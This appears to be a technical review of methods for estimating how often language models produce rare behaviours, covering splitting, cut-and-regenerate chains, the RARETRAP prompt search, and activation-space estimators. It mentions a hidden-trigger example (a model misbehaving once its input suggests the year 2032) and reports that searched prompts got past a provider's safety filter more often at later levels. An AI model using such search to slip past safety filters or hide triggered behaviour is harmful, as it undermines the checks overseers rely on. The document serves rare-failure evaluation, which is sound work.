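Cut-and-regenerate moves rarely change the beginning of the text. In a 100-token response, a uniform cut has only a 5% chance of falling within the first five tokens, which may already determine whether the model refuses a request. An early cut also discards almost everything that made the response unusual. If the cut falls before the first token, the new response is an ordinary draw from the model, and the chain accepts it with probability at most P(s ≥ L). At a level that one response in 100,000 reaches, a full restart would succeed about as rarely as direct sampling.

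Late cuts, by contrast, keep most of the unusual text, so the chain accepts them often, but the copies still share their opening and perhaps the decision that led to the event. A high acceptance rate can therefore be misleading, because a chain might accept half of its proposals and still change only the last sentence over thousands of moves.

Similar difficulties appear in work on reasoning. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses cut-and-regenerate moves to draw responses with probability proportional to p(x)^α, with α > 1. This favours responses to which the model already gives high probability. Each response is built in blocks, with several moves after each block is added. On some tests of mathematics, coding and science, the sampled answers scored close to or above those of models trained further with reinforcement learning. However, the paper warns that chains over long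 texts may need exponentially many steps to converge.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*| choose the cuts more carefully.

They place the cuts where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped, assuming that such points mark real decisions. In a check on mathematics problems, they regenerated the text 16 times from each of several cuts. The number of distinct final answers was 63% of the number of attempts for cuts at the largest jumps in uncertainty, compared with 47% for cuts at the smallest.

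They also prove a result for an idealised tree of texts in which every path has k branching points. Up to constant factors, their chain needs at most k moves to approach its target, while a chain with uniform cuts needs at least T/b, where T is the length in tokens and b is the position of the first branching point. For a text of 3,000 tokens with 20 branching points, the first at token 10, these bounds are about 20 and 300 moves.

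The theorem assumes that the target gives nearly equal probability to every path, so cutting early does not lower the acceptance rate. When the level is high, most new endings from an early cut fail to reach it. Better cuts would lead the chain to propose important changes more often, but would not make those proposals succeed. They would also require token probabilities, because the chance of choosing a given cut would then depend on the text and no longer reduce to a ratio of lengths.

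Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, also concentrate their moves where the model is uncertain, and draw several candidates at each decision point before choosing one. They describe their sampler as approximate. An approximate sampler may be good enough for solving mathematics problems, but in splitting, an error in the sampled distribution can bias the estimate at every level.

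Good answers are weak evidence of correct sampling. Later results for reasoning are also mixed. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested Karan and Du's sampler on 90 competition problems with a four-billion-parameter model. The sampler solved 10%, the same as ordinary sampling, and the share of responses ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. *Power-SMC* (2026) reached similar accuracy to the Metropolis–Hastings approach 7 to 40 times faster by building many responses side by side. This method is closer to splitting along generation.

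### Rare children's stories

The closest precedent for using cut-and-regenerate moves in splitting is a study by Dorman and colleagues, who used them to estimate probabilities. They worked with TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters that writes simple children's stories. They gave it an opening that breaks off in the middle of the word "rhinoceros" and had it write exactly 100 more tokens.

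Their main score was the automated readability index, a formula for the reading age that a text requires:

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

An index value of 1 corresponds to ages five to six, and a value of 14 to a university student. The index was capped at 15, partly because a few extreme completions made the chains reject nearly everything else. In a second set of experiments, the score was the log-probability of the completion.

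Instead of levels, they used tilted distributions, which multiply the original probability of each completion by a factor that depends on its score φ(x):

p_λ(x) = p(x) e^(−λφ(x)) / Z(λ).

A negative λ makes difficult text more common, and a positive λ does the same for easy text. Z(λ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. They sampled from each tilted distribution with transition path sampling, a technique from computational chemistry that cuts a path and regenerates the rest. At a fixed length, the acceptance probability is min{1, e^(−λ(φ(x′) − φ(x)))}. The chain therefore always accepts a change in the direction λ favours and sometimes accepts one in the opposite direction.

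They strengthened the tilt in ten stages in each direction, starting each stage from the end of the previous one. Each chain made 40,000 moves per stage. They discarded the first tenth of each stage, and all of any stage that failed the Gelman–Rubin test, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. This left about seven million of roughly eight million completions, to which they added 200,000 direct samples.

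A method called MBAR (the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio) then combined everything into one estimate of the original distribution. It treats the whole collection as a sample from a mixture of the tilted distributions and gives each completion the weight

w(x) = 1 / Σⱼ [αⱼ e^(−λⱼφ(x)) / Z(λⱼ)],

where αⱼ is the share of the samples that came from tilt j. The constants Z(λⱼ) are unknown, but each is the average of e^(−λⱼφ) under the original model, and the weighted samples can estimate that average. MBAR therefore solves for all the constants together. The probability that the score lies in some range is then the weighted share of completions in that range. For this to work, neighbouring tilts must produce overlapping scores, much as neighbouring levels in splitting must not be too far apart.

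Dorman and colleagues report generating completions with properties expected only once in a hundred trillion samples. Direct sampling with about the same number of generated tokens, some 420 million, produced 4.2 million completions, but none in many parts of the tails. Many of the most difficult texts repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times, which the index counts as one enormously long word, rather than being sophisticated prose. The model gave these repetitive texts surprisingly high probabilities.

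To measure the uncertainty, they repeatedly resampled whole chains and recalculated the estimate. In the tails, the resulting relative intervals were much narrower than those from direct sampling. They also compared the final estimates with those from only the first half of each stage. In parts of the tails, the change was nearly as large as the estimate. They conclude that those values could still change substantially but probably have the right order of magnitude, and that longer chains would help more than additional ones.

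No independent estimate was available for comparison at a probability of one in a hundred trillion. Resampling the chains shows how much they disagree, but it cannot reveal a kind of difficult text that all of them missed. Chains often got stuck in highly repetitive completions when the tilt towards difficult text was strong.

### From tilts to levels

The same moves would work in splitting if the chain accepted any new completion above the current level, instead of weighing the old score against the new. For the 100-token stories, the algorithm would copy the completions that were hardest to read, cut each copy at a random point, generate a new ending, and keep it if the completion's readability index stayed above the current level. The fractions passing each level would give the probability without tilts or MBAR.

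A chain restricted to scores above a sharp level avoids one way of getting stuck. A strongly tilted chain that reaches a completion with an extreme score rejects nearly every alternative, because nearly every alternative scores lower. With a sharp level of 12, a chain can move freely from a completion that scores 15 to one that scores 12.5. But it cannot pass through scores below the level to reach a different kind of difficult text, as a tilted chain can.

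The method could need little computation. If each level multiplies the probability by 0.1, reaching a probability of one in a hundred trillion takes 14 levels. A population of 1,000, with ten moves per particle at each level after the first, would generate about 6.6 million tokens, and the idealised error would be about 35%. These estimates assume that ten moves are enough to make the copies nearly independent, but Dorman and colleagues' chains sometimes failed to converge in 40,000 moves.

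Ten moves could be far too few to change the openings of most copies. Suppose one cut in ten falls within the first ten tokens, and 1% of the resulting completions stay above the level. Each move then has a 0.1% chance of changing the opening, so after ten moves about 99% of the copies still begin exactly as their ancestors did. The number of different openings would shrink at every level.

Chemists have met the same problem in transition interface sampling, which runs separate path-sampling chains above successive thresholds and combines their results into the probability of reaching the last threshold. *Collaborate to decorrelate in path space* (2026) notes that successive paths can be too similar, and describes a remedy in which neighbouring chains exchange paths. For text, a chain at one level could swap its response with a chain at the next whenever the lower chain's response also cleared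 the higher level. The acceptance rule would allow every such swap. Early cuts succeed more often at lower levels, so the swaps could bring new openings to the higher levels. However, the chains at all levels must keep running together.

Dorman and colleagues propose similar exchanges between tilts. They also suggest infilling models, which write a missing passage to fit the text on both sides. Such a model could change an opening without discarding the ending. However, its probabilities would not cancel, so the chain would have to calculate them.

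### A later test with known answers

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested Dorman and colleagues' sampler on events whose probabilities could be measured independently. The model was GPT-2 Small, the responses were ten tokens long, and each event was the appearance of a particular token. To get the reference values, the researchers took about a million ordinary responses and added up the model's probability of producing the token at each step until it first appeared. This gives a precise answer even when the token never appears.

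The average log-probability of the target token over the ten positions guided the chains. Ten chains ran through ten tilts of increasing strength, for a total of 128,000 responses, including direct samples.

| Target token | Reference probability | Share of sampled responses containing it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| atten | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
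| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 |
| sembly | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 |

The sampler estimated the most common event well, was about 35% too low on the next, and never found the other three. Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to the moves, which change only the end of a response and so make isolated kinds of text hard to find. They add that chains can miss an event entirely and still pass the Gelman–Rubin test, because chains that have all missed the same event agree with one another.

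The figures suggest that weak guidance was at least as important. The tilts made "mere" only 1.7 times as common as in ordinary sampling, and "atten" about six times as common. Even a sixfold increase would have produced an average of only 1.4 responses containing "iminary", so finding none is unsurprising. The tilts would have had to make "sembly" about 660 times as common to produce an average of ten hits.

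Averaging over positions also hides the most likely route to some of these events. A word ending such as "iminary" presumably becomes likely only after a particular fragment, such as "prel". If the ending's probability rises 10,000-fold at one of ten positions and stays the same at the others, the strongest tilt makes that response only about 2.5 times as common. The score was still useful in Iterative Unalignment, Yang and colleagues' own method, which trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often. With this score, the method found all five tokens using slightly less compute.

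The test covers five events, one small model and one schedule of tilts that Yang and colleagues did not tune to each event, so its cut-off near one in 100,000 is not a general limit for cut-and-regenerate moves. A larger budget, stronger tilts or a score that rewards a single promising position might have gone further, though strong tilts can also trap the chains. The ten-token responses suited these moves, because even a cut chosen uniformly at random often falls near the beginning. In a response of several hundred tokens, early decisions would be much harder to change.

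Splitting would not require choosing tilts in advance, but it would still depend on the score. If few responses at the highest level contained the target token, the last step would be almost as hard as the original problem.

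## Can splitting measure how often prompts trigger a behaviour?

Splitting over prompts is hard because users' prompts have no known density and changing even one token can lose all progress towards the event. Two groups avoid the second problem by varying real numbers instead of tokens. Eshra and colleagues vary a list of numbers that determines the prompt. Parulekar and Liu use no prompts during the search and vary the model's activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output.

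### From random numbers to prompts

Eshra and colleagues call their method RARETRAP. It involves a target, the model under test, and a surrogate, usually a small open model whose token embeddings define the prompts. Let z be a list of 200 independent standard normal numbers. For each of the 40 positions in the prompt, the method computes a point in the surrogate's embedding space,

e_ℓ(z) = μ + C^(1/2) Q R_ℓ z,

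and chooses the token whose embedding is nearest. Here μ and C are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's token embeddings. The matrix Q carries the 200 numbers into the embedding space, which may have several thousand dimensions, and R_ℓ is a rotation specific to position ℓ. Eshra and colleagues draw Q and the rotations at random once and then keep them fixed.

Rotating standard normal numbers does not change their distribution, so every position has the same chance of containing any given token. But all 40 tokens depend on the same z, so changing z can alter several at once. The probability of a prompt is the total probability of all the lists z that round to it. This total would be hard to calculate, but the Markov chain does not use it, because the chain moves z, whose density is known.

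The resulting prompts are short strings of characters from several scripts and look nothing like ordinary requests. The construction may partly explain this, because the squared distance of e_ℓ(z) from the mean embedding is on average only D/E times that of a real token, where D is 200 and E is the dimension of the embedding space. With 4,096 dimensions the ratio is about 5%, so the nearest tokens tend to be those close to the mean.

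The method sends the target the prompt as plain text and uses only the response, so it works on commercial services that reveal nothing about the model's internals.

### Running the levels

RARETRAP begins with 200 random prompts. If at least 20 trigger the behaviour, it reports the fraction that did and stops. Otherwise it extends the population to 1,000 prompts and starts splitting. At each level it keeps the 100 highest-scoring prompts and runs a chain of nine moves from each, which takes 900 new queries.

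A move proposes a shift to each of the 200 numbers by a random amount between −w and w. It accepts each shift, from z_d to z′_d, with probability min{1, exp[(z_d² − z′_d²)/2]}, which preserves the normal distribution. The target then answers the new prompt, and the chain keeps the whole change only if the response still reaches the current level. The method adjusts w between levels to bring the acceptance rate close to 30%.

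Eshra and colleagues measured two behaviours, over-long responses and repetition. A response counts as over-long when it reaches 20,000 tokens. The repetition score is 1 − D₂D₃D₄, where Dₙ is the fraction of the response's n-token sequences that are distinct, and the threshold is 0.99. The table gives their estimates for over-long responses from eight open models.

| Target | Own embeddings as surrogate | Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
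|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 35.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

They also tested two commercial models with the Qwen3-0.6B surrogate. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the estimated probability of exceeding 6,000 tokens at medium reasoning effort was 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, and that of exceeding 20,000 tokens at high effort was 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. Each estimate took 3,700 queries. For GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" setting, the estimated probability of exceeding 20,000 tokens was 1.3%, based on 1,900 queries. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have received no text.

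For Qwen3-14B with the small surrogate, the levels were 330 tokens, 562 tokens and the final threshold of 20,000. About 39% of the last population reached that threshold, so a response that got past 562 tokens had a good chance of never stopping on its own. Many of these long responses contain a reason to stop. In one from GPT-OSS, "Wait, I'm stuck" repeats until the response reaches the token limit.

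### How well the estimates hold up

Eshra and colleagues ran RARETRAP five times for each of four combinations of target, surrogate and behaviour, and compared the results with direct sampling. For every combination, the average of the five estimates fell within direct sampling's 95% confidence interval, as did most of the individual estimates. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons cover.

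All of their estimates lie in a range where direct sampling is possible but takes many queries. The smallest is 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Direct sampling with the same 3,700 queries would yield 0.86 hits on average, and none 42% of the time. Splitting's idealised error is about 17%, and direct sampling would need about 140,000 queries to match it. Splitting saved little for GPT-5.4, where 1,900 direct queries would have produced about 25 hits and an error of 20%, compared with an idealised 12% for splitting.

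The actual errors are probably larger than the idealised ones. At an acceptance rate of 30%, the 900 moves at each level add about 270 new prompts to the 100 survivors, so the population of 1,000 contains at most about 370 distinct prompts, many of them closely related.

Eshra and colleagues also raised the length threshold for some models to see whether the event remained measurable. Every response of 100,000 tokens is also longer than 20,000, so the true probability cannot rise with the threshold. Yet the estimate for Nemotron-Nano-9B rose from 0.93% at 20,000 tokens to 1.5% at 100,000, and that for Qwen3-14B rose from 0.39% at 20,000 to 0.76% at 32,768. The idealised error for each Qwen3-14B estimate is about 14%, too small to make a near doubling likely. Either the real errors are considerably larger, or the runs used different random matrices and so drew from different prompt distributions.

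The uncorrected ties described earlier also appear in these experiments. With 100 numbers in z instead of 200, and Qwen3-14B as its own surrogate, the length level was 275 tokens twice in a row. In the matching test of repetition, the level failed to advance twice. Each stall would make the estimated probability ten times too low. Eshra and colleagues list the levels for these two runs but give no probability.

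### What the prompt distribution contributes

Changing the surrogate changes the prompt distribution, which can greatly change the estimate. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, replacing its own embeddings with those of Qwen3-0.6B lowered the estimate from 54.5% to 0.93%, a factor of 59. For Mistral-7B, the same replacement raised the estimate almost fivefold.

Using one surrogate for every target allows a fair comparison on that surrogate's prompts, but another surrogate may give a different result. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimated probabilities of extreme repetition were similar for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning (5.7%) and Qwen3.8-27B (5.0%). With Qwen2.5-0.5B, they differed sevenfold (0.61% and 0.088%).

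Prompt length and the choice of projection also affect the results. With Qwen3-14B as its own surrogate, prompts of 20, 40 and 80 tokens gave repetition estimates of 0.37%, 0.041% and 1.2%. With the surrogate unchanged, replacing the projection with a random one that ignores how the embeddings are arranged reduced Nemotron-Nano-9B's median response from the 20,003-token limit to 592 tokens.

Eshra and colleagues do not present their figures as deployment rates. They advise keeping the prompt length and the size of z fixed in any comparison. They also suggest retraining a model on the failures that splitting finds, then estimating the same probability again. The prompts need not be realistic for that purpose, but a lower rate on strings of mixed characters would not show that the model had improved on ordinary requests.

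Reliability engineers call the distribution of demands on a system its operational profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) includes in a language model service's profile the users, their intentions and languages, earlier conversation, retrieved documents and operating conditions, all of which change over time. Forty tokens drawn from an embedding space represent almost none of this. Other methods also need a stated distribution. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates error rates of 0.01% to 0.1% by importance sampling from a specified set of inputs, and *SCARCE* (2026) estimates how often jailbreaks succeed under an explicit threat model.

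An unrealistic distribution can still be useful for finding out whether a failure exists. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until its input indicates that the year is 2032. A tester might be unable to write a convincing newspaper from 2032, because the model could notice an implausible president or some other inconsistent detail. But the tester could randomise the names and details so that a small fraction of the newspapers happened to be convincing. Splitting or another method could then look for a small but positive probability of failure. The distribution would still have to include the trigger, and RARETRAP's strings of mixed characters would almost certainly never look like a newspaper from 2032.

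### When the response is random too

Subset simulation usually assumes that scoring the same case twice gives the same result. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020), for example, explicitly assumes a deterministic score. Eshra and colleagues met this condition for the open models by using greedy decoding. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, they used the provider's default random sampling, so the same prompt might produce 500 tokens one time and 20,000 the next.

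The algorithm still works if each particle is a prompt together with its response because, as Hilton points out, a model's randomness is equivalent to extra random bits in its input. Splitting then estimates the behaviour's overall rate across prompts and responses.

Each move must preserve the joint distribution of z and the response y above the current level, which is proportional to

φ(z) × p(y | z) for responses scoring at least L,

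where φ is the normal density. The chain proposes a new z′ and has the target write a new response y′. The target's probabilities cancel, as they do in cut-and-regenerate moves, so the chain can accept the pair by the same rule as before. If it rejects the pair, it has to keep the old response along with the old prompt. Querying the old prompt again and using the new response could drop the particle below the level.

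This makes the estimate valid, but the reduction in sampling now depends on why some responses score highly. If every prompt has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching the current level, the surviving prompts are no better than the discarded ones, and only about one new response in a thousand reaches the level. The chain hardly moves, and splitting has no advantage over direct sampling. At the other extreme, one prompt in a thousand always produces a long response. If similar prompts do too, the survivors are good starting points for the chain.

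In the Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs, at least some of the progress came from the prompts rather than luck. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of prompts from the original distribution but only about 30% by the fourth level. A stricter filter would lower the estimated overall rate even if the model stayed the same. If a blocked prompt can never produce a long response, the estimated rate at medium effort is about 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ among the prompts that pass the filter. A tester could estimate how much of the remaining progress was luck by sending each surviving prompt again several times and counting how often the long response recurred.

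If luck matters more than the prompt, the chain needs moves that keep part of the response. It could alternate between changing the prompt and using the cut-and-regenerate moves described earlier, which keep the prompt fixed while changing the response. Another option is to score each prompt by its average over several responses, but that multiplies the number of queries and changes the quantity being estimated to the share of prompts whose average score is high.

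### A benchmark with known answers

RARETRAP's checks cover only fairly common events. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a benchmark for much rarer events by using very simple models and events. The model reads a random input and outputs its most likely next token. The task is to estimate the probability that this token is a particular target, such as "tree".

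The transformers tested had one, two or four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Their inputs came from eight distributions, each of which draws every token independently of the others. One distribution produces hexadecimal characters, another produces English words in random order, and a third produces fragments of Python code ending in a colon. The inputs are between 21 and 34 tokens long.

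These models are small enough to run about 4.3 billion (2³²) times for each distribution. Wu and Hilton used the resulting frequencies as reference probabilities and selected up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only about 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls, so direct sampling would nearly always return zero. The reference probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens, because at a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four hits, which gives a relative error of 48%.

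Two of their methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a changed distribution q in which the target token is more common, and then average

[d(x)/q(x)] × 1{the model outputs the target},

where d(x) is the original probability of input x.

Independent token gradient importance sampling, or ITGIS, changes the token probabilities separately at each position. It multiplies a token's original probability by exp(s/T), where s is a gradient-based estimate of the token's average effect on the target's logit and T is a temperature that controls the strength of the change. A logit is the number a model gives each token before converting these numbers into probabilities. ITGIS updates its estimates of s after each of 256 batches. Because it treats the positions separately, it cannot favour a combination such as two identical final tokens.

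MHIS, the Metropolis–Hastings method mentioned earlier, can favour combinations. It samples whole inputs with probability proportional to

d(x) exp(M(x)/T),

where M(x) is the target's logit. Each move chooses a position at random and uses the gradient to propose a replacement token.

Both methods have to find actual inputs that produce the target. According to *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, splitting could be adapted to the task but would also have to search for such inputs. That search can be hopeless even when the probability is easy to estimate. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a chosen output would be infeasible, but we could estimate that output's probability immediately by treating the hash as random.

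Quadratic logit decomposition, or QLD, avoids the search by working with activations. It runs the model on n ordinary inputs and records the activations just before the final layer that computes the logits. It then whitens them, rescaling and rotating them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It splits each whitened activation into a part a along one chosen direction and a remainder b. It then pairs every a with every b, which creates n² artificial activations from n real ones. The estimate is the fraction of these that would make the target the top token.

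QLD produces 4.3 billion combinations from 65,536 real inputs, but it does not have to check each combination. For a fixed b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so QLD can sort the values of a and count how many fall inside it.

QLD's weakness is that it assumes a and b are independent. Whitening removes correlation but not other kinds of dependence. If large values of a occur only with small values of b, QLD will still create artificial activations in which both are large. Wu and Hilton found that adding samples improved QLD only up to a point, after which it remained worse than importance sampling.

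### Splitting over activations

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the same activations. Their method, GA-AMLS (gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting), represents each particle as a whitened activation u with 512 coordinates. The score is the margin

s(u) = target logit − highest other logit,

and the event is s(u) ≥ 0. Computing the score takes only the last steps of the model, a normalisation and one matrix multiplication, so there is no need to run the model on a new input each time.

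The margin changes continuously with u, as it does with the pixels in an image classifier, and the chain can take steps of any size. But the chain also needs a density for u, and the true distribution of activations has no simple formula. Parulekar and Liu approximate it with a prior that gives each coordinate an independent Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which resembles a normal distribution but makes extreme values more common. They base the whitening on 65,536 real activations.

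To move a particle, the method proposes

u′ = u + h∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ,

where π is the prior, h is a step size and ξ is a list of random normal numbers. The gradient term pulls the activation towards values that are typical under the prior. It does not pull it towards the target token; the rising levels do that. The chain then accepts or rejects the proposal by the usual rule.

A run uses 2,000 particles and sets each level so that about 40% of them survive. Reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ therefore takes about 23 levels, and the chain makes 900 moves per particle at each level. The error would be about 13% according to the idealised formula.

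### Why the ranking changes

On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, ITGIS and MHIS often return zero for the rarest tokens because they find no input that produces the target. QLD avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS has less overall bias, but its errors vary more from token to token.

To compare the methods, someone has to decide how much each kind of error should cost. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

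p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

where p is the reference probability and p̂ the estimate. This is infinite when the estimate is zero. They therefore transformed each method's estimates with a formula ap̂^c + b, choosing the constants to minimise the loss for each input distribution. The constant b turns every zero into a small positive number. With this adjustment, the average losses on the four-layer model were 1.48 for MHIS, 1.92 for ITGIS and 2.16 for QLD.

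Parulekar and Liu object that choosing the constants requires the true probabilities, which an investigator would not have in practice. Their alternative, the shifted-power Bregman loss, scores the raw estimates. For a single token it is

∫ from p to p̂ of (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt,

multiplied by p^(α−2) so that the same relative error costs about the same at any rarity. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets the balance between underestimates and overestimates.

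At α = 1.5, an underestimate and an overestimate by the same factor have the same loss. Ignoring ε, the loss for an error by a factor of m is 2(√m + 1/√m − 2), or about 3.0 for a tenfold error. At α = 2, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss, which is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. For thousandfold errors, the losses are 992 and 5.9 respectively.

The table shows the average losses that Parulekar and Liu report for models with one, two and four layers.

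| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 84,000 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,000 | 860 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,500 |

The importance sampling methods, which beat QLD in Wu and Hilton's comparison, come last here because this comparison doesn't hide their estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the QLD code, which improved its results. When overestimates and underestimates are penalised equally, GA-AMLS does best on the one-layer and four-layer models and is roughly level with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalised more, QLD does best on all three. GA-AMLS underestimates a few tokens by a factor of a thousand or more, and at α = 2 those tokens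 account for most of its average penalty, while QLD's overestimates add little to its own.

None of these averages is good in absolute terms. Every target has a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so a constant guess of 10⁻⁷ would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100. By the formula for α = 1.5, the loss for that guess would be at most 16.2 on any token, which is less than the best average in the table. The comparison is unfair to the estimators, because choosing 10⁻⁷ depends on knowing the range in advance, but it shows how much a minority of very large errors raises the averages.

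Uncertainty in the reference probabilities also affects the ranking. When Parulekar and Liu excluded tokens with fewer than 20 or 50 hits among the 4.3 billion reference inputs, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD at α = 1.5. It still did better on all three models for tokens with 50 to 199 hits (probabilities of roughly one to five in 100 million), so its advantage seems real for rare tokens but not across the whole range.

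GA-AMLS is also slow for such small models. It takes about 400 seconds per target token on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds for QLD and 132 for MHIS. Judging by the operation counts Parulekar and Liu report, running it on 256 tokens would take about half as much computation as the 4.3 billion direct samples, which give the probabilities of all the tokens at once. The comparison should favour GA-AMLS more for larger models, because the computation for a full run of the model grows much faster than the computation for its last step.

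### Activations that no text produces

The largest errors persist across repeated runs, so close agreement between runs does not show that the estimates are accurate. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times on each of 264 targets. Repeated estimates for the same token typically differed by no more than about 25%, but the typical spread of errors between tokens ranged from a factor of five in some settings to more than a thousand in others.

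The Markov chain does not seem to be the main problem either. Its acceptance rate stayed near the intended 57%. In the runs that Parulekar and Liu examined, the scores lost most of their dependence on earlier values within about 9 to 13 moves, far fewer than the 900 moves the chain makes at each level.

The remaining problem is the prior. GA-AMLS estimates the probability that an activation drawn from the prior would produce the target, but we want the probability for activations produced by real inputs. The two distributions may agree closely on common activations and still assign probabilities that differ by many orders of magnitude in the tail. Fitting the prior to ordinary inputs tells us little about the tail, because a sample of those inputs produces almost no rare activations.

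Parulekar and Liu tested how the choice of prior affected estimates for 12 target tokens on the two-layer model with hexadecimal inputs. With a normal prior, the estimate was at least a thousand times too low for 11 of the 12. With Student-t priors, this happened for six tokens at ten degrees of freedom, one at the standard setting of five, and none at three. The choice of prior mattered much less on the English and colon inputs. An investigator without reference values could not directly tell whether the prior was making a large difference.

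The standard prior also causes errors by treating coordinates as independent. Suppose one unusual phrase pushes ten coordinates above 4 at once. Under this prior, each coordinate has a probability of about 0.005 of exceeding 4, so the probability that all ten do is about 10⁻²³. If the phrase occurs once in a million inputs, that estimate is far too low. Parulekar and Liu tested a prior in which the coordinates tend to be extreme together, and it removed the one remaining thousandfold underestimate on the hexadecimal inputs.

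GA-AMLS can also overestimate a probability. The prior gives some probability to every region of activation space, including regions that no input can reach. If the target token is the top prediction only in such a region, its true probability is zero, but GA-AMLS will give a positive estimate. This risk grows with each level of splitting, because each level moves the particles further from the activations that real inputs produced. Parulekar and Liu recommend combining the estimates with checks on actual inputs. These checks may fail for the rarest target tokens, where they are most needed, because ITGIS and MHIS often find no input that produces those tokens.

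A more basic limitation of the score is that one activation determines only one next token, while a harmful answer or an endless response depends on many. Wu and Hilton point out that a filter could easily block a single forbidden token. Scoring a longer behaviour would require changing activations and then having the model generate a whole response, which would take much more compute. There might also be no prompt that produces the altered activations.

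### Prompts written by another model

Wu and Hilton suggest a different input distribution, the output of a separate generative model. Splitting could use it without a surrogate's embeddings or a prior over activations. One language model would write the prompts and the target would answer them. Cut-and-regenerate moves would rewrite the ends of prompts instead of responses.

Every particle would then be readable text, and the event could be anything a judge can score in the response. The estimate would apply to the prompts that the first model writes. Those prompts could resemble real use if the model's developers had trained it on recorded conversations.

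Openings would still be hard to change, and this could matter more for prompts, because a prompt's opening often fixes its subject. If the behaviour appears only for a few unrelated subjects, a population that began with survivors from only one of them could miss the others.

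## How does splitting along generation steps work?

A cut-and-regenerate chain has trouble replacing the opening of a text because it must discard everything that follows. Splitting along generation steps avoids this by copying or dropping openings before the rest of the text exists.

### A prefix as a complete state

To split a process that unfolds over time, we must be able to save a run, restart it from the saved state and draw new random numbers after each restart. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026) sets out these conditions for simulated failures of wireless networks, where each checkpoint must store everything the simulator needs to resume.

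A language model easily meets the conditions for splitting. The probability of the next token depends only on the prompt and the tokens so far, so these make up the whole state. If we copy a 50-token prefix ten times, each copy continues as an independent draw from the model given that prefix, without Markov chain moves. The copies' outcomes are correlated because they share their first 50 tokens, but we can calculate how much this adds to the error.

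That calculation uses the prefix value, the probability that a prefix, continued by the original model, ends in the rare event A:

ψ(x₁, …, x_t) = P(A | the response begins with x₁, …, x_t).

Before the first token, the prefix value is p, the probability we want to estimate. After the last token, it is 1 if the response is in the event and 0 otherwise. In between, it can rise or fall with every token, but its average over the possible next tokens always equals its current value. For example, if a prefix has value 1% and one continuation in ten raises it to 9%, the other nine must lower it to about 0.11% on average.

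If we knew the prefix values, we could decide exactly which prefixes to sample more continuations from, but measuring them by brute force would require direct sampling from every prefix. Splitting methods therefore use a guide, which is any quantity computed from a prefix that tends to separate prefixes with high values from those with low values.

### Adaptive splitting on trajectories

One way to use a guide is to rank whole responses by the highest score they reach during generation. For text, the algorithm would work as follows.

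1. Generate N complete responses, score each one at every checkpoint and at the end, and record its highest score.
2. Set the level at the lowest of these N highest scores. Drop every response that never scored above it, and multiply the running estimate by the fraction that remains.
3. For each dropped response, pick a survivor at random. Copy the survivor's text up to the first checkpoint at which it scored above the level, and have the original model write a new ending.
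4. Score the new endings and repeat from step 2 until every response has reached the final threshold. Then multiply the running estimate by the fraction of the population that is in the event.

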